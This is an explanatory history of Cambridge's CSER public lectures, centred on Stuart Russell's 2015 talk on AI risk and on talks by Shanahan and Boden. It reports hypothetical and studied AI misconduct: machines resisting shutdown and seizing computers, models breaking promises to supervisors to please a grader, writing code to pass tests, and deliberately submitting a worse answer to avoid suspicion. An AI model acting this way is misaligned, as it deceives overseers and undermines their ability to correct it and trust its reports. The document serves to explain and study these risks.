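# The Public Lectures of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

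## How the lectures began and how they have been run

Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge study threats to human survival, such as engineered viruses, nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). CSER has held free public lectures on these subjects since 2014 and put many of the recordings online. Most of the lectures have not been about AI, but speakers on that subject include the computer scientist Stuart Russell in 2015, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton in 2023 and the historian Yuval Noah Harari in 2024.

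CSER's founders were Huw Price, then Cambridge's Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy; Martin Rees, then Astronomer Royal; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Hebden (2015), in *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, traced the idea to 2011, when Price, on his way to a conference dinner in Copenhagen, happened to share a taxi with Tallinn. Tallinn told him that he spent much of his time trying to persuade people to pay attention to the risk from AI. Price was startled to hear this from someone so successful in the computer industry. Back in Cambridge he spoke to Rees, who was already known for his interest in threats to humanity's future, and the two arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture there so that all three could meet. At that meeting they agreed to set up the centre.

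The centre's website went up in June 2012 and the university announced the launch that November. Under Rees's influence, CSER quickly took on synthetic biology, climate change and geoengineering as well as AI, which probably explains why the lectures range so widely.

In its first years, CSER defined an existential risk as a risk of human extinction. It now describes its subject as risks of extinction or of civilisational collapse, which some people might survive. Following the talks on AI requires a few more terms. Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine with the general cognitive abilities of a person. A superintelligence is a machine far more capable than people at almost all intellectual tasks. Much of modern AI runs on neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units. A network's weights are the adjustable numbers in which it stores what it has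 learned. In 2015, when the lectures were new, Hebden reported that some leading developers expected human-level AI within 30 to 40 years and that others thought it could take 300.

### 2013 or 2014?

Some accounts date the lectures from 2013. A plan certainly existed by August of that year, when the centre's acting manager posted an *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, announcing that a seed donation from Tallinn would pay for a lecture series, workshops, public outreach and grant writing. Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) would host CSER and help with logistics. CSER later announced two more donors, both from finance, whose money would go partly towards organising lectures.

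The nearest thing to an open CSER event in 2013 was a free public discussion at Robinson College on 29 October. According to The Lecture List's *The Internet of Things and the boundaries of humanity* (2013), CSER founder Price, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan and two other speakers discussed what happens when automated decisions become too fast for people to perceive, let alone control. The university's communications office organised the event as part of the Cambridge Festival of Ideas, and the research institute RAND Europe sponsored it, though the topic would have suited CSER well.

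CSER (2014) called the lecture of 26 February 2014 its "inaugural lecture". A month later, the journalist Kate Whitehead, in *Cambridge University study centre focuses on risks that could annihilate mankind*, also described it as the centre's first.

### The inaugural lecture

All three founders spoke at the lecture, titled "Existential Risk: Surviving the 21st Century". CSER's *Public Lecture* (2014), a notice posted six days beforehand, invited everyone to Lady Mitchell Hall, with free entry, no registration and drinks afterwards. The co-hosts were the Cambridge groups of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. Both belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to help others most.

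CSER did its own publicity. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER posted *Cambridge (England) lecture* on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI early, to ask where else he might advertise. Readers suggested the colleges' weekly emails, student societies and posters in the departments, and one advised him to make clear which Cambridge he meant. Another offered a mention in the newsletter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group working on AI risk. More than 300 students, professors and members of the public came to the lecture.

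It is harder to establish what the audience heard than how many people attended. In their abstract, Price, Rees and Tallinn (2014) argue that the greatest threats to human survival in the coming century may come from our own technology, that the benefits of that technology are enormous if we can avoid the pitfalls, and that a small part of humanity's talent should therefore go into making sure we do. The abstract does not mention AI or any other particular technology. The university published the 87-minute recording as video and audio without a transcript, and neither CSER's report of the evening nor the discussion on LessWrong covers who argued what.

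The founders' views from around that time are recorded elsewhere, but those sources don't show what was said in the lecture. Rees told Whitehead that the main threats to human existence "now come from people, not from nature". In his 2003 book *Our Final Hour*, he had put the chance of civilisation ending this century as high as 50:50, though the end of civilisation is a good deal less than extinction. Tallinn's concern was AI, as the taxi story shows. Price told Hebden that CSER had deliberately filled its advisory board with highly respected people "to counter any perception of flakiness". Public lectures by a philosophy professor and the Astronomer Royal fit that strategy. Rees wanted the risks from AI and synthetic biology to become as mainstream a concern as climate change, and thought that a lot of awareness-raising remained to be done.

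The talk drew little response on LessWrong. The post *First talk by CSER* consisted of a link to the recording, the abstract and CSER's description of itself. A commenter linked to another talk that Tallinn had mentioned, and somebody from CSER announced a redesigned website. One reader asked, "so, what are the risks ? Is it secret ?", which was a fair question, since the abstract named none. Nobody in the thread discussed the founders' arguments.

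### Seminars alongside lectures

In January 2015 CSER began a monthly seminar series. The centre was still mostly a network of people, though it had raised the money for three postdoctoral researchers, who were to arrive by the summer. At the first seminar, on 16 January, two scientists debated experiments that had made the bird flu virus H5N1 transmissible through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research.

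Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, argued that the work was too dangerous because an accidental release, though unlikely, could start a pandemic that killed more than a billion people. A two-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths, for instance, amounts to 2,000 expected deaths. Lipsitch estimated that each year of such research in one laboratory was equivalent to causing at least 2,000 deaths. He told Hebden afterwards that the research would be too dangerous even if his estimate was off by a factor of 1,000. Derek Smith of Cambridge, a co-author of the original H5N1 study, replied that a natural pandemic could easily arise too. He said governments cannot tell whether to spend millions on stockpiling antiviral drugs or culling poultry without knowing which mutations matter and how well vaccines work against them.

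The seminars brought specialists to Cambridge to argue over a research question, and CSER hoped that the contacts would grow into workshops and joint projects. Public lectures, like the inaugural one, were open to anyone, but so were some of the seminars, and CRASSH recorded them and filed them with the lectures. In April 2015 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave a seminar comparing natural with man-made extinction risks, a theme close to that of the founders' lecture, and it also ended with drinks. The same year, Shanahan spoke on AI in February and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden in June. In November the philosopher Jane Heal spoke on what evolution, intellectual history and philosophy can tell us about human beings, and CSER billed her talk as a public lecture.

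### What the lectures were about, 2016 to 2018

CSER grew from one researcher to eight between September 2015 and August 2016, according to CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016), and in the same period public lectures became a regular thing. The best list of them is the University of Cambridge's *CSER Public Lectures*, on the university's events site, Talks.cam. It has these 13 entries:

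| Date | Speaker | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 9 May 2016 | Paul Ehrlich | Population, environment and extinction |
| 6 September 2016 | Yuval Noah Harari | The rise of "data religion" |
| 18 October 2016 | Kevin Esvelt and Luke Alphey | Engineered biology against disease |
| 29 April 2017 | Heather Douglas | Responsibility and inequality |
| 2 May 2017 | Terrence Sejnowski | Deep learning and human intelligence |
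| 8 May 2017 | Doyne Farmer | Economics and risk reduction |
| 10 May 2017 | Hilary Greaves | Overpopulation and climate change |
| 26 July 2017 | Jonathan Wiener | The "tragedy of the uncommons" |
| 25 September 2017 | Heather Roff | New technologies and nuclear weapons |
| 29 October 2017 | Max Tegmark | Being human in the age of AI |
| 29 November 2017 | Laura Kahn | Emerging diseases |
| 29 January 2018 | Sabina Leonelli | Reusing big data |
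| 28 February 2018 | Jared Diamond | National and personal crises |

Only Sejnowski's and Tegmark's titles are plainly about AI. Harari's talk on data could loosely count as a third, and Roff's and Leonelli's titles touch on related subjects. The other eight have no obvious connection to AI. Two lectures were on population, by Ehrlich and Greaves, and two were on infectious disease, one by Kahn and one by Esvelt and Alphey together. So perhaps one lecture in four or five during these two years was about AI.

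The list of talks is incomplete. Its header gives a total of 15, two more than the list shows. One of the missing two is probably a 2024 lecture by the physicist Athene Donald, which the university filed in the same series, according to its page *Reflections on the legacy of Sir Joseph Rotblat*. Other CSER lectures are in different lists. The inaugural one is under "Philosophy Events", and one from 2020 is in a second list with CSER's full name.

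### Six a year, and the Blavatnik lectures

In a report to its management board in late 2018, CSER said it would "continue to hold at least six public lectures each year", most of them in connection with a workshop. For example, in September 2018 CSER held a workshop on cybersecurity risks to nuclear weapons as AI advances, and Wade Huntley of the US Naval Postgraduate School followed it with a public lecture on North Korea's nuclear policy. In October Eli Fenichel of Yale spoke on how to measure natural capital, the economic value of things like forests and fisheries.

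The target of six lectures was realistic, since CSER had held eight in 2017. But its report on November 2018 to April 2019 listed workshops, a book launch and an art exhibition, and no public lectures. Three followed in the autumn of 2019. Unless there were others over the summer that left little trace, CSER missed its target that year.

The autumn lectures were part of the Blavatnik Public Lecture Series. The first recorded lecture in the series was Jason Matheny's, on 1 October at Trinity College. Matheny had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and had since founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. CSER advertised his subject as the Georgetown center's approach to AI and American national security. Of the four Blavatnik lectures in 2019 and early 2020, only this one focused on AI. On 30 October Zia Mian, a Princeton physicist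 who works on nuclear disarmament, gave a lecture titled "A Conceivable Horizon of Horror". On 18 November Grethe Evjen spoke about the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which stores crop seeds in the Norwegian Arctic.

Rachel Bronson, then head of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, gave a lecture early in 2020. The magazine's experts set the Doomsday Clock closer to midnight when they judge humanity to be nearer to catastrophe, and they had just moved it to 100 seconds to midnight. In *Why is the Doomsday Clock the closest its ever been to Midnight?*, Bronson (2020) explained what midnight means and what goes into setting the time, and discussed how much confidence the result deserves.

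After CSER wrote its next report in February 2020, COVID-19 forced it to go back and mark events as postponed, and it warned that it might have missed some. The next Blavatnik lecture on record took place on 11 October 2022. Aarathi Krishnan, an adviser on foresight at the UN Development Programme, asked whether uncertainty about the future might be an opportunity for greater equality if more people helped imagine it (Krishnan, Liveley and colleagues, 2022, in *Grey Mirror*). A classicist, a playwright who is also an investor, and a co-founder of The Long Time Project joined her on stage, so the event was as much a panel as a lecture.

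Hinton's lecture followed in 2023, and Harari's, co-hosted by King's College, in 2024. The subjects remained varied. On 9 May 2024, Donald spoke in person and over Zoom about Joseph Rotblat and the responsibility of scientists, at a joint event with British Pugwash, part of an international movement of scientists against nuclear weapons. The artist and writer Georgina Voss gave a lecture, announced in CSER's *Experiencing Complex Systems*, on what it is like to live inside complex technological systems.

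The historian of science Lorraine Daston gave the most recent lecture on record, on 18 September 2025. In CSER's *Calculating without Statistics*, she discussed what insurers do when a disaster threatens their own survival. The San Francisco earthquake of 1906 bankrupted about twenty insurance companies, and Hurricane Betsy in 1965 was the first Atlantic storm to cost more than a billion dollars. After such shocks, executives have to ask what counts as an insurable risk. Admission was still free, but people now needed a ticket. There seems to have been no public lecture in 2026.

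### Where the recordings are

The older recordings are on the university's media server, in CRASSH's *The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* (2015), a collection of 23 items. It starts with the founders' lecture and includes public lectures, seminars and talks by visitors, such as David Denkenberger's on how to feed everyone after an asteroid impact or a nuclear war. The collection has all eight of the 2017 lectures in the table but is incomplete for 2016 and 2018.

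Later recordings are more scattered. Bronson's and Krishnan's are on CSER's website, and CSER promised to put Daston's on its YouTube channel. A video of Donald's lecture is on the site of its co-host, British Pugwash, in *Video of Annual Lecture and Interview*.

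## Stuart Russell's 2015 lecture on the long-term future of AI

On 15 May 2015, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a CSER public lecture at Trinity College titled "The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence". According to CRASSH's *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence* (2015), tickets ran out before the lecture. In the preceding months, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the technology entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Bill Gates had publicly warned about the risk from AI, and some AI researchers had dismissed their warnings. Russell wrote in his abstract that he would argue instead that "a fundamental reorientation of the field is required".

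Russell and Peter Norvig wrote the standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, and in its first edition they already asked what would happen if AI researchers succeeded. Russell was also on CSER's advisory board. According to *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), notes by the charity evaluator GiveWell, he said that some colleagues took any talk of risk as an attack on AI by people afraid of technology. In January 2015 he drafted an open letter calling for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) reported that thousands of people had signed it by April.

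Russell's argument is easiest to follow in slides that share the lecture's title, but he showed them at a different event, a closed meeting that CSER helped to support. The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists them for 3 January. People who heard or watched the Cambridge lecture confirm that it covered recent progress, the danger of a wrong objective, confinement, inverse reinforcement learning and comparisons with other kinds of engineering. The intelligence explosion, instrumental goals, the point about extreme values and the replies to four objections come from the January slides, and Russell may not have used all of these points in Cambridge.

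### The biggest event in human history

In Cambridge, Russell described advances that had startled even experienced researchers. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov, a robot could fold towels, and a DeepMind program had taught itself to play Atari video games better than people, given only the screen image and the aim of raising the score. In the recording reposted by 33rd Square's *The Long-Term Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he said that such systems cause "the 'holy cow!' moment" because they learn with very little hand-programming. He added that AI had become good enough for everyday products, so even a small improvement could now earn a company millions of dollars.

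Russell would not say when human-level AI would arrive, because nobody can predict breakthroughs, but he thought it might not be many decades away. He believed that achieving it would be the biggest event in human history. He compared ignoring safety because success was not imminent to driving towards a cliff and hoping to run out of petrol first.

In January he had explained why the event would be so big. More intelligence might help people avoid wars and ecological catastrophes, and perhaps even become immortal. It might also grow beyond anyone's control, as the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965. A machine that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first such machine would be the last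 invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Russell's slide left out this condition, though most of his talk is about it.

Good's conclusion doesn't quite follow, because each improvement might be harder to find than the one before. If the difficulty grows faster than the designers' ability, progress slows. New chips and experiments also take time. But Russell's main argument requires only that machines become much better than people at achieving their goals, even if this happens slowly, without an explosion.

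### Competence with the wrong objective

Russell told the Cambridge audience that he was less worried about machines spontaneously becoming malevolent than about machines making competent decisions that don't rest on the assumptions people make. He called the problem value misalignment, a mismatch between the objective a machine pursues and what people want. In his January slides, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, he compared it to the stories of King Midas, the Sorcerer's Apprentice and the genie who grants three wishes. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) gave an everyday example from the textbook in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. A robot vacuum cleaner that is designed to clean up as much dirt as possible, and can empty its own container, will repeatedly dump and clean up the same dirt, so the designer should have made a clean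 floor the objective.

Russell thought the field had overlooked such mistakes because it treats choosing the objective as someone else's job. In an essay for the website Edge, he pointed out that researchers will praise a machine's decisions and blame its objective for bad results. We don't excuse people that way, but expect them to learn what is desirable as well as how to get it.

A silly vacuum cleaner is harmless because its owner can switch it off. Russell's argument about instrumental goals explains why that might not work with a more capable machine. Whatever a machine's final goal is, it is more likely to succeed if it stays in operation, keeps its goal, and gains computing power and money. For example, a machine that has to calculate as many digits of pi as possible will calculate fewer if someone turns it off and more if it takes over other computers. If it plans well enough, it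 will resist being turned off and try to take over other computers, even without a survival instinct. The argument applies only to a machine that can foresee being switched off and do something about it. DeepMind's Atari program couldn't because, as Russell told Quanta Magazine, it could act only inside the game.

Russell then said that when an objective leaves out something people value, the best plan for that objective often pushes the missing thing to an extreme. As an illustration (not Russell's), suppose a machine manages an island of 100 fields, of which *x* grow grain and the rest are woodland. The islanders need both, and their welfare is *x* × (100 − *x*). The machine's objective is to grow as much grain as possible.

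| Fields of grain | Fields of woodland | Islanders' welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 1,600 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 60 | 40 | 2,400 |
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The islanders would be best off with 50 fields of each, but the machine gets its highest score by felling every tree. A weak machine that could convert only 60 fields would leave them almost as well off as possible, and the objective would have looked good while it converted the first 50 to grain. The mistake therefore shows only when the machine becomes capable enough. Requiring at least 30 fields to stay wooded would help, but the machine would then leave exactly 30, and anything else the designers forgot, such as clean water, would still be at risk. Russell was right to write "often", though, because the machine may leave the missing thing alone if it doesn't compete with the objective for land, money or anything else.

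### Why not lock it up?

One response is to keep a superintelligence in a sealed computer. In Cambridge, Russell said he had a hunch that constraining it would not work and that researchers should work on its motivations instead. His January slides suggest why. A completely sealed system is useless, so it has to produce some output, if only answers to questions. Even to answer questions, it has to decide which calculations are worth doing, which may require a goal-seeking program inside it. He also considered asking one superintelligence to check whether another's design was safe, but he wasn't sure that checking a decision-maker is any easier than making equally good decisions.

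This argument is weaker than the one about objectives. Russell had told GiveWell that a machine that could only judge whether statements are true would be less dangerous than one that acts, because most of the harm would depend on what people did with its answers. That is a reason to count confinement as a partial safeguard, even if he was right that it can't be the whole solution.

### Inferring what people want

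Inverse reinforcement learning made Russell hopeful. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine receives rewards, such as points in a game, and looks for the behaviour that earns the most. In the inverse version, it observes behaviour and works out what reward the behaviour is meant to earn. Russell's example was a household robot whose owner gets out of bed, grinds some brown things in a noisy machine, does something complicated with steam and milk, and then seems happy. The robot should conclude that its owner values coffee in the morning, without itself learning to want coffee.

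In his slides Russell proposed that the machine start from a broad Bayesian prior, which means giving some probability to a wide range of things that people might want. It then updates those probabilities with Bayes' rule:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D)

Here R is a possible objective and D is the behaviour that the machine has observed. The probability that a person has objective R, given D, is the probability of D if R were the objective, times the probability that the machine assigned to R beforehand, divided by the overall probability of D. As an invented example, suppose the robot starts with equal probabilities that its owner prefers coffee or tea. Coffee lovers make coffee on 90% of mornings and tea lovers on 20%. After seeing the owner make coffee once, the robot should raise the probability that the owner is a coffee lover to 0.45 / 0.55, or about 82%. After a second morning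 of coffee, it should raise it to about 95%.

Russell also wanted the machine to be risk-averse. With a broad prior, such a machine would avoid actions that might be terrible under some objective it still considered possible, and it would ask people before doing anything drastic. On the island, it would suspect that the woodland mattered to somebody and check before cutting it down.

The hard part is P(D | R), which requires a theory of how people act on what they want. Russell acknowledged that humans are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed. A smoker who buys cigarettes may want to smoke, or may want to quit and keep failing. The purchases look the same either way, so observing more of them won't show which is true. Russell answered that machines can also learn from people's attitudes to human behaviour, which are found throughout books, films and the web. He told Quanta Magazine that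 machines could see "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why". This would help with the smoker, who has probably complained about the habit, but the machine still has to decide how far to believe what people say about themselves.

Disagreement between people poses a different problem, because even a machine that knew exactly what everyone wanted would have to weigh one person's wishes against another's, and it couldn't learn how from observation alone. Russell suggested that machines might do nothing where values conflict, though he admitted this could be difficult. A machine that allocates hospital beds, for instance, has to favor some patients over others. He expected moral philosophy to become a major industry.

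Russell called his goal "provably beneficial AI", and he described a similar phrase, "provably aligned", as "a deliberately provocative statement". He had no proof in 2015, but he hoped for one showing that a machine would learn enough of human values not to be very harmful, even if it misunderstood some details. Proofs about machines in the real world do exist. For example, one can prove that aircraft guided by air traffic control software will not collide, assuming only that they accelerate within certain limits. But Russell and colleagues recognised that such a proof fails if its assumptions are false, and that it may guarantee the wrong thing. Nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check it against. Proof is even harder for a program that can rewrite itself, because Alan Turing showed that no general method can decide even whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

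Russell wanted all AI researchers to treat safety as part of their job. He said that civil engineers don't divide into those who build bridges and those who make sure that bridges stay up, and that nuclear fusion researchers treat containing the reaction as part of their work. He hoped that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which had been willing to debate autonomous weapons in January 2015, was becoming less reluctant to discuss ethics and politics.

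### The objections he expected

Russell answered the claim "It'll never happen" with a story from physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford called the hope of getting power from atoms "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell's slide adds Szilard's remark that he felt the world was headed for grief, as if it belonged to the same week. Szilard was describing an experiment that demonstrated the idea more than five years later, in March 1939, as Russell made clear in a reply to critics quoted on LessWrong.

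The story shows that a great expert can be confidently wrong about what is impossible, but not that human-level AI is likely. One could collect as many stories of experts who promised too much. In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) complained that AI researchers had overpromised every few years, and that funding and careers collapsed each time. Russell and colleagues made a better argument when they compared safety research to home insurance, which is worth buying even if the house probably won't burn down. This argument requires only a non-negligible chance that human-level AI will be built, though early research must also be of some use. Russell thought early research would be useful because standards and regulations take a long time to develop, while commercial and military momentum grows.

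The slides contain no written reply to the second objection, that it is too late to stop AI. Russell's answer to the charge of Luddism partly covers it, since he wanted research to continue in a safer direction rather than stop. But if companies are racing too hard to stop, they may also be racing too hard to change direction. Russell had warned GiveWell that regulation might struggle to keep up with such a race.

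Russell cited biology to counter the claim that nobody can control research. At the Asilomar meeting in 1975, scientists restricted their own experiments on recombinant DNA, and the US later banned editing the human germline, which makes genetic changes that children inherit. These cases prove that restraint is possible, but it can fail, as it did in 2018 when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins. AI also has far more money behind it than germline editing ever had. But Russell argued that AI would be easier to police than biology because a superintelligence would need a lot of infrastructure, whereas nearly anyone can splice genes into bacteria.

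Russell answered the charge of Luddism by saying that nobody calls a fusion physicist a Luddite for wanting containment. That is a fair reply to name-calling, but a fusion reaction dies out if the hot gas escapes, so physicists need containment to get any power at all. An AI system with a slightly wrong objective, by contrast, may work well and make money for years. Russell thought that the market would help, since nobody would buy household robots after one had cooked the family cat for dinner. However, buyers can respond only to failures they notice, and the island's grain machine would have satisfied its buyers until it passed 50 fields.

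Lanier also argued, more persuasively, that if cheap drones are killing people, it makes little difference whether terrorists or an algorithm control them, so society should worry about the drones. Russell's slides contain a partial answer, that a machine with an internet connection could affect the world through words alone, as people do. If so, there is no short list of dangerous devices to control. But Lanier was right that controlling weapons is worthwhile whoever uses them, and Russell's argument is consistent with that.

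### Reception

The few recorded responses to the lecture are favorable. Krakovna (2015), in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, recommended it on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which Russell also advised, and noted that he addressed many misconceptions about the risks. The first item in the institute's list of resources, *About Artificial Intelligence*, is a video with the lecture's title. A university course page, *Stuart Russell on the Future of A.I.*, called the lecture "an excellent presentation" and well worth its hour and twenty minutes.

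The writer Cory Doctorow also posted about a talk by Russell that summer, but probably not this one. The blog post that mentions it, *On the long-term future of artificial intelligence* (2015), describes a 30-minute talk. None of these responses came from the researchers whose minds Russell wanted to change, so they can't show whether he persuaded any sceptics.

### From inverse reinforcement learning to the Reith Lectures

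In 2016 Russell and three Berkeley colleagues published a paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an idea he had already listed in the January slides. In later slides, titled *AI: The Story So Far*, he described it as a two-player game in which the robot aims to maximise what is valuable, but only the human knows what that is. The robot therefore has a reason to ask questions, and the human has a reason to teach instead of doing the task in the most efficient way.

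The same uncertainty might solve the problem of the off-switch. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the owner knows which case it is and will switch the robot off only when the plan is bad, waiting for the owner's decision is worth 6 on average, so the robot does best by leaving the switch alone. But if the owner chose wrongly more than 40% of the time, the robot would do better by going ahead without asking. A robot that was certain of the plan's value would gain nothing by waiting.

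Russell took the argument to general readers in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Gorillas now depend on humans for their survival, and he wrote, in a passage quoted by the NZ Herald, that "we do not want to be in a similar situation" with superintelligent machines. He also replied to Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who had argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell answered that a machine could exceed people in every relevant dimension, as Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) recounted. In 2015 he had agreed with part of Kelly's point, telling his audience in Puerto Rico that machines have no IQ and would develop a few narrow abilities first.

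In 2021 Russell became the first computer scientist to give the BBC's Reith Lectures, as the Center for Human-Compatible AI noted in *Stuart Russell: The Biggest Event in Human History*. The first of his four lectures was titled "The Biggest Event in Human History", a phrase he had used in Cambridge six years earlier.

### What current models show

Researchers can now test part of Russell's diagnosis on real systems. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training, saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. They asked whether the models cared about the task or about pleasing the grader, the automatic process that scores their work. These motives normally lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers distinguished them by changing what the models believed. They trained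 one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained another on documents that reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies coding tasks that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over training. In some cases, the model acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning and still did what it believed the grader would reward. The upward trend was stronger on some tests than on others, and the results don't show how models behave after safety training.

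Other evidence supports this. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current systems that routinely write code to pass particular tests or play down problems to score well. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". They also cite work from 2025 in which training models to cheat on tasks made them behave worse in unrelated situations.

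All this supports Russell's claim that competence and a wrong objective are enough to cause trouble, without malevolence. It is weaker evidence for the rest of his argument, because breaking a promise to finish some code is much less serious than seizing resources, and Redwood considers the misaligned motives still somewhat incoherent. The objective also went wrong in a way that Russell's examples don't cover. Midas got exactly what he asked for, whereas o3's tendency to please its grader over its developers grew during training without anyone asking for it.

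Developers have adopted part of his remedy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first is trained to score well on those predictions. As in inverse reinforcement learning, the machine learns the objective from people. But the standard method then treats the learned objective as correct, whereas Russell's machines were supposed to remain uncertain about it and so ask before acting. For reasoning models, developers have since returned to fixed objectives. They use rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Designing such objectives is still largely trial and error even for experts, according to *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026), which proposes asking people about their preferences to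 set the weights in a reward function.

The o3 results also raise a problem that better inference wouldn't solve. Russell's robot starts with the aim of serving people and only has to find out what they want. The late version of o3 had learned from the invented documents what its developers wanted, but often did what the grader would reward instead. Inverse reinforcement learning could give such a model a more accurate picture of human values, but Russell's plan also needs a way to make the model act on those values, and developers who train neural networks by reward cannot simply write that motive in.

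## Other speakers on AI, 2015 to 2017

On 20 February 2015, three months before Russell's lecture, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London gave a seminar for CSER called "Minds Like Ours: An Approach to AI Risk". He proposed copying a machine's motives from people, a different approach from Russell's. So many people came that CSER later apologised to those who couldn't get a seat. Margaret Boden, Terrence Sejnowski and Max Tegmark also gave talks on AI by the end of 2017, and the four speakers disagreed even about whether human-level AI was coming.

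### Shanahan's case for human-like AI

People who write about AI risk often warn against anthropomorphism, assuming that a machine will think or feel as a person does. In the abstract of his talk *Minds Like Ours*, Shanahan (2015) accepted this warning for an AI that engineers design from first principles. Such a machine would reach its goals in ways that are hard to predict and therefore hard to control, especially if it could improve its own design. But engineers could set out to make human-level AI human-like, most obviously by basing its architecture on the brain.

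A reporter for International Business Times heard Shanahan present this as a choice between two options. The first was a ruthless optimiser without moral reasoning, which could be dangerous without malice because of the instrumental goals that Russell also described. The second was a machine based on human psychology and perhaps neurology that could recognise others, form relationships, communicate and feel empathy. "Right now my vote is for option two," Shanahan said. He feared that companies would build the first because "capitalist forces" reward ruthless maximisation, and that armed forces would build it in case their rivals did. He still thought it too early to ban any AI research.

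Shanahan described one way to build the second kind in his book *The Technological Singularity*, published later that year. *Removing Humans from the AI Loop* (Perkowitz, 2016) reports that Shanahan thought existing computers could simulate the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain if someone could map them. Engineers could then scale up the artificial mouse brain and add parts for abilities such as language. Shanahan acknowledged that this would take breakthroughs nobody could yet specify.

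In his abstract, he raised an objection to his own plan, asking whether we "really want to create an artefact" that can suffer as well as empathise. He couldn't dismiss the question by saying that computers are never conscious, because Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, criticised some supporters of integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, for saying this about conventional hardware. In an essay, *Consciousness In Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that a machine could have some parts of human consciousness without others. Human-level intelligence needs awareness of the world, because it needs language and people use language mainly to talk about the world. It doesn't obviously need feelings. But a machine with many goals can fail at all of them, and he wasn't sure whether that would count as suffering. People might find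 out only after such machines existed.

The philosopher Tim Crane debated Shanahan in Cambridge in 2016. Gayne reported on the event in *Can we make machines that feel?* for the student newspaper *Varsity*. Crane agreed that artificial consciousness was possible in principle, since one could build a human being, but said that AI researchers were not doing this and "shouldn't be".

A more serious problem for Shanahan's argument is that people are not especially safe. Most people feel empathy, yet people have fought wars and kept slaves. They also live among others of roughly equal power who can punish them. Shanahan expected human-level AI to lead "almost inevitably" to superintelligence, which might have no such equals. A machine could also start with a decent human character and change a great deal as it became superintelligent. The main argument for the second option is therefore that the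 first is worse.

The press was most interested in the politics. *Capitalist forces could create ‘uncontrollable’ artificial intelligence* (2015), a news report that a blog reposted, used his warning as its headline. A later Big Think article repeated his main points but claimed that he, Musk and Hawking had written an open letter to CSER, apparently a confused reference to the letter Russell had drafted that January.

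### Boden's doubts

Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, gave a public lecture on 19 June 2015, five weeks after Russell's. Her title was "Human-level AI: Is It Looming or Illusory?" and her answer was close to "illusory". In *Human-level AI* (2015), Boden wrote that artificial general intelligence "isn't on the horizon" and might never be achieved. Without it there would be no Singularity, the point at which machines improve themselves beyond human control. But in an interview for Oxford University Press, *On the Singularity, emotions, and computer consciousness* (2016), she said that AI could probably surpass people in principle, because there is "nothing magical about the mind/brain".

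She named three obstacles. The first was relevance, which she called a conceptual version of the frame problem. A program that plans to carry a cup of tea across a room has to work out that the tea will move with the cup and that the walls won't change colour. It can't check every fact in the world, so it needs a way to ignore nearly all of them, which people do without noticing. The second was the lack of a semantic web, in which authors would label the meaning of their pages so that programs could reason with it. The third was computer vision.

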